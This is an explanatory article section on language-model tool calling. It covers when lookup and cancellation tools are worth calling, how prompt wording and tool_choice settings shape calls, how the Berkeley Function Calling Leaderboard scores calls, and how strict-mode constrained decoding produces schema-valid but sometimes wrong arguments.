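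Calling a tool that only reads data will often be worth these costs. Suppose that without a lookup the model gives the wrong delivery date in five replies out of 100, and each mistake costs the shop four euros of staff time. A lookup that prevents those mistakes saves an average of 20 cents per reply and might cost one cent. The shop would then save money by having the model call `get_order` every time, including the 95 times out of 100 when its guess would have been right.

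The same reasoning fails for `cancel_order`. An unneeded cancellation doesn't check anything, so it has no benefit to offset the harm. The customer who only asked whether she could still cancel loses her order, and she can't get it back if the item has since sold out. We can't tell from the experiments how often this would happen, because their tools search, look up information or calculate, and When2Call doesn't run its tools.

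A general instruction to call tools less often doesn't account for this difference. The instructions that Sun and colleagues tried applied to all the tools at once, so in the shop a warning about expense might prevent useful lookups as well as unwanted cancellations. The shop's program can treat each tool separately, running `get_order` immediately and holding `cancel_order` until the customer confirms.

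## What developers write to make a model call a tool

Developers can't read a closed model's hidden states, so they influence its tool calls through the text in tool descriptions and the system prompt, and through a few request settings. In early 2026 Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested how much this text matters for coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit code.

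### Vercel's test

Next.js 16 added functions that are too new for the models' training data, so an agent working from memory tends to get them wrong. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (27 January 2026, according to MCP Directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills*), the engineer Jude Gao compared two ways of supplying the current documentation. One was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that the agent can open when it needs them. Opening a skill is in effect a call to a read-only tool. The other was AGENTS.md, a text file in the project's main folder that the agent receives on every turn. Gao put an 8-kilobyte index in that file, listing where to find each page of the documentation, and the agent still had to open the pages.

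Vercel checked whether the agent's code built, whether it passed lint (an automatic search for likely mistakes) and whether it passed functional tests.

| Set-up | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill, no instruction to use it | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

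Without an instruction to open the skill, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project and then open the skill before writing code. After that, the agent opened the skill at least 95% of the time.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. When Vercel wrote "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project first, it got both right. Vercel calls the differences dramatic but gives no pass rates for the two wordings, so the only concrete evidence is this one task.

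Oddly, the agent gained nothing overall when it opened the skill in 44% of cases without an instruction, yet raising that to 95% added 26 points. Perhaps it had been opening the skill on tasks it could already do, much as GPT-5.5 searched for the wrong names in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. It could also be chance. Vercel doesn't state the model or the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table fits a set of 19. If there were 19, the index beat the instructed skill by four tasks, and the drop from 63% to 58% on the functional tests is a single task. Vercel thinks the unused skill may have caused that drop by distracting the agent. Vercel also rewrote its tests partway through because some had been ambiguous or covered functions the model already knew, and it isn't clear which version the 56% comes from.

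Vercel's theory is that the index won because it left the agent no decision to make, but this can't be the whole explanation, since the agent still had to decide to open a page. The index kept the file names in view at all times and came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered from training. The test doesn't separate those two effects.

This is one company's test of its own framework. MCP Directory lists two more tests from early 2026 and says that the three reached different conclusions. In *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, the website builder Wix called the answer "more complicated" than it had expected. Still, the basic failure is hard to dismiss, because more than half the time the agent didn't use a tool it needed until somebody wrote a sentence asking it to.

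### What the providers advise

Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each argument means, and what the tool doesn't return. Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version adds that the company must trade on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company.

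OpenAI suggests an "intern test", which asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. If the intern would need to ask questions, OpenAI advises adding the answers to the prompt. OpenAI recommends putting the conditions for using a tool in the system prompt, while Anthropic puts them in the tool's description. This probably makes little difference, because both companies insert the descriptions into the system prompt. They differ more on examples. Anthropic has a field for sample arguments and recommends it for complicated tools, but OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse.

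OpenAI also suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. The model can find and load the rest through a search tool. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, the guide to an old format, recommended no more than three to five tools.

Another way to shorten the list is to merge tools. Anthropic's example is a single tool with an `action` argument in place of separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging a code change. But if the shop merged `get_order` and `cancel_order` into `manage_order`, its program could no longer tell from the tool's name whether a call was a harmless lookup or a cancellation. It would have to read the `action` argument before deciding whether to hold the call for the customer's confirmation.

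### Why Anthropic now tells developers to stop shouting

Developers whose models called tools too rarely often wrote their instructions in capitals. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that such prompts may make Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) call tools too often, because these models respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier ones. It advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quoted an earlier wording of this advice in March 2026. Anthropic also says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many calls.

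Vercel's agent was calling tools too rarely at about the same time. This is consistent with Anthropic's warning about prompts that push too hard, because Vercel's problem arose with no instruction at all.

The tendency then reversed. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same preference in the next version, which came out on 28 May 2026 according to the Hong Kong website UD (2026). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* add that the tendency also depends on settings, mainly effort, which controls how much the model thinks and works on a request.

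| Claude model | Tendency, according to Anthropic | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Over-call if the prompt pushes hard | Use plainer wording |
| Opus 4.7 | Calls less than Opus 4.6 | Describe when and why to use the tool |
| Opus 4.8 | Favours reasoning over calls | Raise effort, or explain when and how to use the tool |
| Sonnet 5 | Calls more readily than Sonnet 4.6, but less so with thinking off | With thinking off, add an explicit nudge |
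| Fable 5.1 | At low effort, searches less than Fable 5 | Raise effort, or say what to look up |

A developer who had toned down a prompt for Opus 4.6 might therefore have found a few months later that Opus 4.8 searched too little. Anthropic publishes no call rates with this advice, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences are.

Anthropic's sample instruction for Fable 5.1 tells the model to search when a question centres on a name it doesn't confidently recognise, or a name from a fast-moving field such as AI. It also explains that partial knowledge makes an outdated answer sound authoritative. The wording isn't emphatic, but it is more specific than "only if necessary", which hardly affected most of the models in When2Tool.

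### One description written three ways

The shop could describe `cancel_order` in any of these ways:

- Vague: "Cancels an order."
- Emphatic: "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool whenever a customer mentions cancelling."
- Conditional: "Cancels one order that has not shipped and refunds the customer. Use it when the customer asks to cancel a particular order. Do not use it when the customer only asks whether cancelling is still possible. If several orders are open and the customer has not said which one, ask. A cancellation is final."

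No one has tested these three, so what follows is only what the providers' guides lead one to expect.

According to Anthropic, Claude by default calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation. With the vague description, "cancel A-1042 and give me my money back" should work. "Can I still cancel A-1042?" is riskier, because the description doesn't distinguish asking about a cancellation from requesting one. If the customer has three open orders and doesn't say which she means, a model may pick one anyway.

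The emphatic description might help a model that calls the tool too rarely. Anthropic's warning implies that Opus 4.5 or 4.6 would cancel too many orders. Removing the capitals wouldn't be enough, because the description would still apply to a customer who only asks whether she can cancel. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 interprets instructions literally, so it might cancel her order too, despite its general preference for reasoning.

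The conditional description should produce the fewest mistakes because it covers the confusing cases, but the model can still ignore it. Anthropic offers developers a block of instructions for agents that handle payments, and says the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", so a person should approve every call to a tool that can move money. Anthropic also suggests giving the agent a tool that only queues a payment for a person to release. The shop could similarly declare `request_cancellation` instead of `cancel_order`.

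### Settings that take the choice away

Developers can also restrict the model's choice with a parameter called `tool_choice`. OpenAI and Anthropic offer much the same options under slightly different names:

| Setting | What the model returns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic (`auto`, the default) | Text, calls or both | Any kind of over-calling or under-calling |
| Required (`required` at OpenAI, `any` at Anthropic) | At least one call | An unneeded call, the wrong tool or wrong values |
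| One named tool | A call to that tool | An unneeded call or wrong values |
| None (`none`) | No calls | Text that claims an action took place |

Forcing a call guarantees a request but can't supply information the customer never gave. Suppose the shop forces `cancel_order` and the customer has written only "Hello". The schema requires an order number, so the model has to put something in that field. Anthropic gives a milder example without a forced call. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude, particularly the Sonnet models, may request the weather for New York in Fahrenheit. Opus models are much more likely to ask for the location, and Sonnet is more likely to ask if the prompt tells it to think first.

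A forced call rules out both remedies. Anthropic forces it by writing the start of the model's reply, so the model can't begin with a question, and it also skips its thinking. Strict mode wouldn't catch an invented order number. The shop could allow an empty value for `order_id`, or use the required setting and declare a second tool, `ask_customer`, to give the model a harmless call to make. The shop also has to switch back to the automatic setting after the first call, because the loop never reaches a final answer if every response must contain a call.

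Changing the setting partway through stops Anthropic's servers from reusing stored work on the earlier part of the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*. That reuse normally makes repeated queries cheaper. OpenAI has an extra setting, allowed tools, that limits the model to some of the declared tools without changing the list, so the stored work can still be reused.

Sources disagree about whether forcing a call makes answers worse. Anthropic says its testing shows that performance shouldn't suffer when the model can't write an explanation before the call. *Thinking with forced tool choice*, part of Narrative's API documentation, describes models that silently stop reasoning and give "measurably worse answers". Narrative therefore rejects requests that ask for both thinking and a forced call. Neither company gives figures for its claim.

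The recent Claude models Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 return an error if the developer tries to force a tool call. Anthropic recommends the automatic setting, with strict mode for the arguments. In the forum thread *Responses API allowed_tools tool_choice parameter now failing for GPT-5*, developers using OpenAI's API reported that a working request began failing overnight, although they had changed nothing. OpenAI then released a fix.

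When a lookup is always necessary, the most dependable option is to have the program run it instead of leaving the decision to the model. The shop's program can run `get_order` when the customer opens the chat from an order page and include the result in the first query. OpenAI similarly advises developers to merge functions that always run one after the other.

### Retesting after a model change

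Current models seem to need little urging to call a tool. A plain sentence was enough to get Vercel's agent to open the skill nearly every time, and Anthropic now treats extra emphasis as a cause of errors. But models do seem to need a fair amount of information, because they can't infer that a cancellation is final at this particular shop, or that the staff want the model to ask when there are several open orders.

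The right amount of urging depends on the model, and Anthropic tells developers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model and to recheck it before applying it to another. *Better models worse tools*, a developer's blog post from July 2026, argues that newer Claude models follow unfamiliar tool formats less well than Opus 4.5 did. Its author suspects that training inside Anthropic's own coding tool, which tolerates slightly malformed calls, did little to stop the models from adding invented fields. The author could not observe that training, so this is a guess, but developers with their own tools would want to know whether they are affected.

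The shop can find out by testing the old and new models on saved customer messages, perhaps 50 that clearly ask for a cancellation and 50 that only mention one. It can run each message several times on both models without carrying out the calls, and count missed and unneeded calls separately. If the new model requests cancellations for six of the customers who only mentioned cancelling, and the old model did so for just one, the tool description needs another sentence before the shop switches.

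## The Berkeley leaderboard: how a call is scored as right or wrong

The shop's own test of 100 saved messages would show how two models handle `cancel_order`, but not how they handle other people's tools. For a broader comparison, developers often use the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test from the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley. Salesforce, which has worked with the project on an audio version, traces the test's origins to 2022, when the Berkeley researchers couldn't find an open model that called functions reliably. They trained their own and then needed a way to measure it.

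BFCL scored some of its early questions by running the model's call. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a loaded die shows a six 60% of the time, and the user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has to call `calc_binomial_probability` with the right numbers. Running the call works for a self-contained calculation but not for outside services. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) described the results for REST APIs, which programs reach over the web, as brittle because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls.

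*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) relies on comparing the structure of a call with answers written in advance. This comparison doesn't require running the functions, so it can cover thousands of them.

### One call through the matcher

Suppose the shop has a tool called `move_delivery`, with two required text arguments, `order_id` and `date`. A customer writes, "Please deliver order A-1042 on 15 June instead." A test question built on this message, in the style of BFCL's, would come with a list of accepted values for each argument:

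```json
{
  "move_delivery": {
    "order_id": ["A-1042"],
    "date": ["15th June", "June 15"]
  }
}
```

The model answers `move_delivery(order_id="A-1042", date="15 June")`, and the scorer checks it in five steps.

1. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that holds the function's name and each argument separately. A call with a missing bracket fails here.
2. It compares the function names, which match.
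3. It checks that both required arguments are present and that the model hasn't added any the schema doesn't declare.
4. It checks the types. Both values are text, as they should be. The bare number `1042` would fail.
5. It looks for each value in the accepted list. "A-1042" is there, but "15 June" isn't, so the whole call counts as wrong.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper about sending each request to the cheapest adequate model, reports a real case in which the matcher rejected "15 June" because the answer key had "15th June", though any person would accept that date. The paper says that the matcher ignores only differences in capitalization. *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated guide, says that it also ignores spaces and common punctuation. The date fails under either rule because the missing "th" still counts as a difference.

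If the model had moved order A-1024 instead, the score would also have been zero. The difference would matter a great deal to the shop, but both failures count the same in the accuracy figure.

### How often the matcher rejects a good call

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker after reviewing rejected calls from five datasets, including BFCL. The old matcher rejected a book search because its two keywords were in the reverse order of the answer key. It rejected another call for leaving out a page number of 0, even though the tool's description gave 0 as the default.

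They ran both checkers on GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL questions. The model scored 84.1% with BFCL's checker and 86.7% with theirs. Their checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected, and rejected six that BFCL's accepted. The checkers therefore disagreed on about 3% of the questions, which is a small share but could easily reorder models a point or two apart.

The gap was far larger on other datasets. On CONFETTI, BFCL's matcher scored the same model at 0% and the new checker scored it at 53%. Most of this is irrelevant to the leaderboard, because those datasets use schema and answer formats the matcher wasn't built to handle. For instance, it crashes on the standard JSON Schema type `object`. But the gap does matter to developers who use the matcher for their own tests.

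The tolerant checker may also accept wrong calls. For text of more than one word, it falls back on a small language model that measures similarity, and accepts a score of 0.85 or more. "15 June" and "16 June" could well score that high, so BFCL may have been right to reject some of the 67 calls.

Other benchmarks have tried different compromises. *CONFETTI* (2025) gives partial credit for text arguments based on how closely they match the reference. *PluginEval* (2026) uses a language model to judge calls against a reference call that people have verified. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a language-model judge but dropped it because it often passed calls with subtly wrong values. Two swapped digits in an order number are that kind of error. A fixed matcher at least makes the same mistakes every time, and it costs almost nothing to run.

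### Parallel calls, users' functions and abstention

Some BFCL questions need several calls at once. In one, a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The model should return three calls, and the scorer accepts them in any order because none depends on another. Other questions offer several functions, and the model has to pick the right one.

Version 2, released in August 2024, added "live" questions, which use functions and prompts contributed by companies and hobbyists. The name is confusing because Agarwal and colleagues scored these questions by matching, which doesn't contact any API. *Notation Matters* (2026) nonetheless left them out on the grounds that they depend on public APIs whose responses change.

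BFCL also includes irrelevance questions, in which none of the available functions can do what the user wants, so the right response is to make no call. Any reply without a call passes, a gap that When2Call was built to fill. Relevance questions test whether the model makes a call when a function does fit.

Llama Stack, an open-source framework from Meta, includes a version of the BFCL scorer that counts output it can't parse as no call. When no available function is relevant, a model that tries to call one but forgets the closing bracket therefore passes, just like a model that correctly declines.

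The live relevance set is small, and according to EvalScope, a library for running benchmarks, version 4 leaves it out of the overall score. In a set of 20 questions, for example, each would be worth five percentage points, so one lucky answer could look like progress. Under-calling still lowers a model's score in other categories, because the model fails every ordinary question on which it makes no call, but the overall score doesn't show how often this happens.

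### Multi-turn tasks and the final state

Matching works badly for longer tasks, which a model can often complete in several ways. Version 3, from September 2024, added conversations in simulated environments, including a file system, a messaging service, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. BFCL does run these calls, because running them in a simulation can't harm anyone.

In one conversation, the user asks the model to add the company Omega Industries to a watchlist, and later to buy 150 shares at the current price. The model has to look up the company's symbol, add it to the list, fetch the current price (457.23) and place the order. If it writes "Sell" for "Buy", or 1,500 for 150, the account ends up in the wrong state.

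Agarwal and colleagues explain that a turn passes only if the final state equals the state that the reference calls produce and every result those calls return appears somewhere among the model's results. The scorer doesn't compare the calls themselves, so a model can make a mistake, read the error, try again and still pass. In their runs, between 12 and 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call, depending on the model.

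BFCL passes a conversation only if every turn passes. A model that gets each turn right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 66% of four-turn conversations. Some harder versions of the tasks withhold a function or a required detail, so the model must notice what is missing. Others add extra material to the environment, such as filler files.

The second condition sometimes fails a model that found the right information. *Forethought* (2026), a paper about a different way of planning tool calls, gives an example in which the user wants to see a recent support ticket. The reference fetches ticket number 1, while the tested system lists all of the user's tickets, including that one. Neither approach changes the environment, but the system fails because its results don't contain the reference's exact output.

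In a less clear example from *Forethought*, the system looked up two airport codes and logged in before booking a flight, while the reference did neither. *Forethought* calls both steps necessary. The lookup seems sensible because the user gave only city names, but the user also supplied an access token, so logging in again may not have been necessary. *Forethought* also attributes some rejections to an exact comparison of calls, which conflicts with the account by Agarwal and colleagues.

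Scoring by final state can also be too lenient. If a model cancelled the wrong order and then restored it, the database could end up correct, but in a real shop the customer would already have received a cancellation email and the item might have gone to someone else. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays BFCL's multi-turn tasks and checks the sequence of calls at each step, which catches errors that later calls repair.

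### Version 4 and the overall score

Gorilla announced version 4 on 17 July 2025, with tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity. The search questions need several steps. To name the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea, for example, the model has to identify the tea, then the country, then the person. A harder variant removes the snippets, the short extracts that normally accompany search results. The memory tasks give the model different kinds of storage, such as a store of named entries or a running summary, and test whether it can use what it has saved.

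The format sensitivity test applies to models that receive tool descriptions as plain text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that BFCL can query a model in two ways. Native mode uses the API's function-calling fields, and prompt mode relies on the prompt alone, as developers did before June 2023. The test measures how much accuracy changes when the prompt describes the tools or requests the calls in another notation. A large change suggests the model's score depends partly on the prompt's layout.

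The overall score is a weighted average of five parts, which EvalScope lists as follows:

| Part | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Web search and memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations in simulated environments |
| Live | 10% | Single-turn calls to functions that users contributed |
| Non-live | 10% | Single-turn calls to functions that the team collected |
| Hallucination | 10% | Making no call when no function fits |

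Format sensitivity has no weight in this formula, and single-turn calls count for only a fifth of the total. A model that scores 95% on each of the last three parts, 60% on multi-turn tasks and 50% on agentic ones gets 66.5% overall. Perfect scores on the last three parts would add 1.5 points, while ten more points on agentic tasks would add four. This weighting suits a company choosing a model for long research tasks. A shop that only needs `get_order` and `cancel_order` would learn more from the live and multi-turn results.

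The weights have changed, so an overall score from version 4 also isn't comparable with one from version 3. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the downloadable test, warns that the summary scores count any part the user hasn't run as zero.

### Where models do well and badly

The latest release on that page is dated 23 March 2026. A third-party copy of the leaderboard from September 2026 still ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, at 77.47%. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5, so the table probably leaves out many of the strongest current models. The higher scores quoted since then come from the models' own developers.

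Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but struggled with memory, decisions made during a task, and long tasks. In a summary for general readers, they also listed deciding when not to act as a weakness.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. GPT-5.3-chat got 84.1% of the single-turn questions right by BFCL's own matcher. On 150 turns taken from BFCL's conversations, GPT-5.4 led with 77.3%, and every other individual model, including GPT-5.3-chat, scored below 72.7%. The researchers started each turn from the correct state so that earlier mistakes couldn't carry over, which should have made the task easier than BFCL's version.

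The test set-up caused some of those failures, however. The researchers required a tool call in every request, so seven of the eight models kept calling tools up to the limit of 21 per turn. An extra call could spoil a turn the model had already solved. GPT-5.3-chat repeatedly called `echo`, a command that prints text, to report its answer. An error in rebuilding the file system also made 98 of the 745 long-context turns impossible. The true gap between single calls and longer tasks is therefore hard to measure from these numbers.

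Small models do very badly on the agentic part. Wizwand's *Tool-use Reasoning on BFCL V4*, a third-party table from June 2026, includes these models, all with about eight billion parameters:

| Model | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-2-8B | 8.9% | 22.6% |
| xLAM-2-8b-fc-r | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.5% | 11.6% |

The first two are models trained specifically for function calling, but that training evidently didn't prepare them for chains of searches. Frontier models are much better at this. Opus 4.5 scored 77.47% overall, so it must have scored at least 43% on the agentic part, even if it scored 100% on every other part.

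### How much to trust a ranking

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). On BFCL version 4, they disagreed on 40 of 200 tasks. If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, a two-point lead means very little unless the errors affect both models equally.

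There are reasons to be careful with that figure. All the BFCL runs came from one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Two of the researchers work at CoreThink AI, and the paper introduces its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and reports that its verdicts match the experts' 95.5% of the time. The paper calls the three reviewers independent. *Forethought* describes what appears to be the same review, also with three reviewers and about 89 hours of work, but doesn't claim that they were independent of the system under development, and says no outsider has audited their corrections.

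The same audit also contains a good argument for BFCL's approach. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. A fixed matcher with some errors in its answer key is arguably preferable, because people can find and correct them.

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025) lists the Berkeley team's corrections to accepted answers, to the reference results for REST calls, and to Java and JavaScript questions. Six months earlier, IBM had raised concerns about the REST, Java and JavaScript categories. Such corrections make the scores more accurate but harder to compare over time, because an unchanged model can gain points when the answer key changes.

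Contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material in training, is harder to assess. Anyone can download BFCL's questions and answers, and the user-contributed questions, new in 2024, have been available for two years. Training on similar data might also improve a model's performance on BFCL more than on an unfamiliar shop's tools. For example, FunReason-MT, one of the public datasets that Agarwal and colleagues used, contains questions from 13,530 recorded runs in environments built in BFCL's style. None of this shows that any particular model's score is inflated, but a high score is weaker evidence of general skill than it was when the questions were new.

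The BFCL matcher gives full marks for `cancel_order` with order A-1042 if that is what the user requested. The shop also needs to know whether the order has shipped or belongs to somebody else. Even perfect marking wouldn't check this, because the order in the test doesn't exist.

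## Strict mode: arguments that always fit the schema and can still be wrong

The Berkeley matcher first checks that a call parses and that its arguments have the declared names and types. Strict mode, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer, guarantees this in advance, with a few exceptions. It relies on constrained decoding, which people were already trying on open models when OpenAI released function calling in 2023.

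### Blocking tokens one step at a time

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how OpenAI builds the constraint from a developer's schema. The whole procedure goes like this:

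1. The server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every text the schema allows.
2. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next. An opening brace is fine at the start of the arguments, but not after `{"ord`.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.
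5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the arguments are complete.

Now suppose a customer's order A-1042 consists of a lamp and a chair. She wants to drop the lamp, keep the chair and get part of her money back. The model starts writing a call to `cancel_order`, which allows only "full" and "store_credit" as values for `refund`. With invented probabilities, and treating each value as a single token, the mask does this:

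| Value of `refund` | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| partial | 0.6 | 0 |
| full | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| store_credit | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The new probability of "full" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Whichever value the software picks, the call fits the schema and cancels the chair as well.

Without the mask, the model would have written "partial" 60% of the time. The shop's validation would have rejected that call, and the model could have told the customer that it can't cancel half an order. The mask therefore raises the share of wrong calls that pass validation from 40% to 100%.

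The schema is partly at fault because it has no value for what she wants. Strict mode doesn't force the model to call the tool, so a model that reads the schema carefully may explain the problem in text instead. But once it has started the call, it can't express "partial". The shop could add a third value, such as "needs_staff", and have its program pass those requests to a person.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

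OpenAI launched this feature, under the name Structured Outputs, on 6 August 2024. With it, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 100% on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, compared with 93% without it. gpt-4-0613, one of the two models from June 2023, scored below 40%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better models, and the mask added the last seven points.

The test measured only whether the output fitted the schema. OpenAI warned that the values could still be wrong, and that the guarantee did not cover several calls requested at once. Before then, function calling had no such guarantee, though Willison wrote that in his experience it usually returned valid JSON.

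OpenAI now guarantees schema-valid arguments when the developer sets `strict: true` on a supported model and the schema uses only the supported part of JSON Schema. Its servers reject other schemas with an error. Schema Gateway's *OpenAI structured output guide*, from a company that sells a tool for fixing such schemas, explains that objects must rule out undeclared fields and that optional fields must often be made required but allowed to be empty. The shop's `cancel_order` already rules out undeclared fields and requires both arguments.

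Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for Claude. Anthropic also guarantees that the tool name is valid, which would have prevented the calls to an undeclared `python` function that developers reported in 2023. Anthropic's ready-made tools for operating a computer or a browser don't accept the strict setting.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists two exceptions in which the output may not fit the schema, even if the schema is supported. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, so the response contains a refusal instead of the arguments. It may also reach the output length limit and stop partway through, leaving something like `{"order_id": "A-10`. According to *Structured generation hidden complexity thresholds*, a page on a third-party website, the same exceptions apply to Claude, and a request to Claude fails if it has more than 20 strict tools or more than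 24 optional arguments per tool.

OpenAI and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* both tell developers that they no longer need to retry because of schema violations. This advice is reasonable if the program checks the stop reason before reading the arguments. Keeping the validation step in the shop's Python would also catch a cut-off call, and it adds almost no overhead.

A new schema takes time to prepare. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says this can take about 90 seconds on its Bedrock service, which then stores the grammar for 24 hours. If the shop allowed only the logged-in customer's open orders as values of `order_id`, the model could never write somebody else's order number. But every customer would then need a new schema, and some would have to wait for it.

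### How much of a schema the software enforces

The guarantee depends on the engine, the software that turns a schema into masks. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on schemas from a collection of 9,558, most of them from public code on GitHub. It recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to schema-valid output. The table shows the second figure for two open engines, OpenAI's engine, and an unconstrained model.

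| Schemas | No constraint | XGrammar | Guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 93% | 96% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 79% | 86% | 29% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 28% | 41% | 9% |

OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from schemas its servers rejected. It accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output fit every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas and produced valid output for only 41% of those. The open engines ran with a one-billion-parameter model and had 40 seconds to prepare each schema, so their figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

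An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues ran the four open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through some invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. If a schema limits `quantity` to 10 and the engine ignores that limit, the model can still write 500. Developers who run open models therefore have good reason to validate the output, especially since the same model's tool calls can vary in reliability between servers.

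Constraints can make generation faster or slower, depending on the engine. On the function-call schemas, Guidance needed about 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 without a constraint, because it can fill in tokens such as an argument's name when the grammar allows only one option. Outlines, another open engine, took about 30 milliseconds per token and spent over three seconds preparing each schema.

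These results date from early 2025, and the engines have probably improved since. Guidance scored best on most measures, but the benchmark is available from the Guidance project's repository, so an independent repeat would be welcome. Still, the shop has little to worry about here, because its schema is small and schemas for function calls were the easiest group for the commercial engines.

### OrderBench: valid orders that are wrong

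*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often a schema-valid request is also what the customer wanted. Its benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant orders for a menu of seven items. The orders fall into ten categories of 30, including simple requests, removed ingredients, allergies and unavailable items.

The model must turn each order into a JSON object that accepts it, asks for clarification or rejects it on safety grounds. An accepted order is correct only if every item, quantity, size, change and dietary restriction matches the answer key. Li counts an "unsafe acceptance" when the model accepts an order the restaurant must not carry out because of an allergy, a diet, or an unavailable item or ingredient.

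Li ran four open models twice on every order, first with a prompt that contained the schema and asked for JSON, then with the provider also enforcing the schema. The second run used the strict setting for a whole reply rather than for a tool call, but the task of filling in the fields is the same.

| Model | Schema-valid: prompt → strict | Right: prompt → strict | Unsafe acceptance: prompt → strict |
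|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

The strict setting produced the correct format every time, but it changed the share of correct orders by less than five points for every model. For GPT-OSS and Qwen, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The strict setting did significantly reduce unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

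The most common labelled error was inventing something that isn't on the menu, which happened in 16.2% of strict outputs. Unsafe acceptances occurred in 16.1%, and some outputs had both errors. When a customer asked for "Classic burger with pineapple", Qwen accepted the order, though the restaurant doesn't offer pineapple on a burger. It also accepted fries with cheese sauce for a customer who had just said she wanted no dairy.

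The next most common error, in 8.1% of outputs, was applying a change to the wrong number of items. For example, when a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen put avocado on both.

A schema could rule out pineapple as an invented extra by listing the allowed extras for each item, so Li isn't quite right that a schema cannot do this. But the mask might then replace "pineapple" with "bacon", just as it replaced "partial" with "full", and the kitchen staff would have no reason to question the order.

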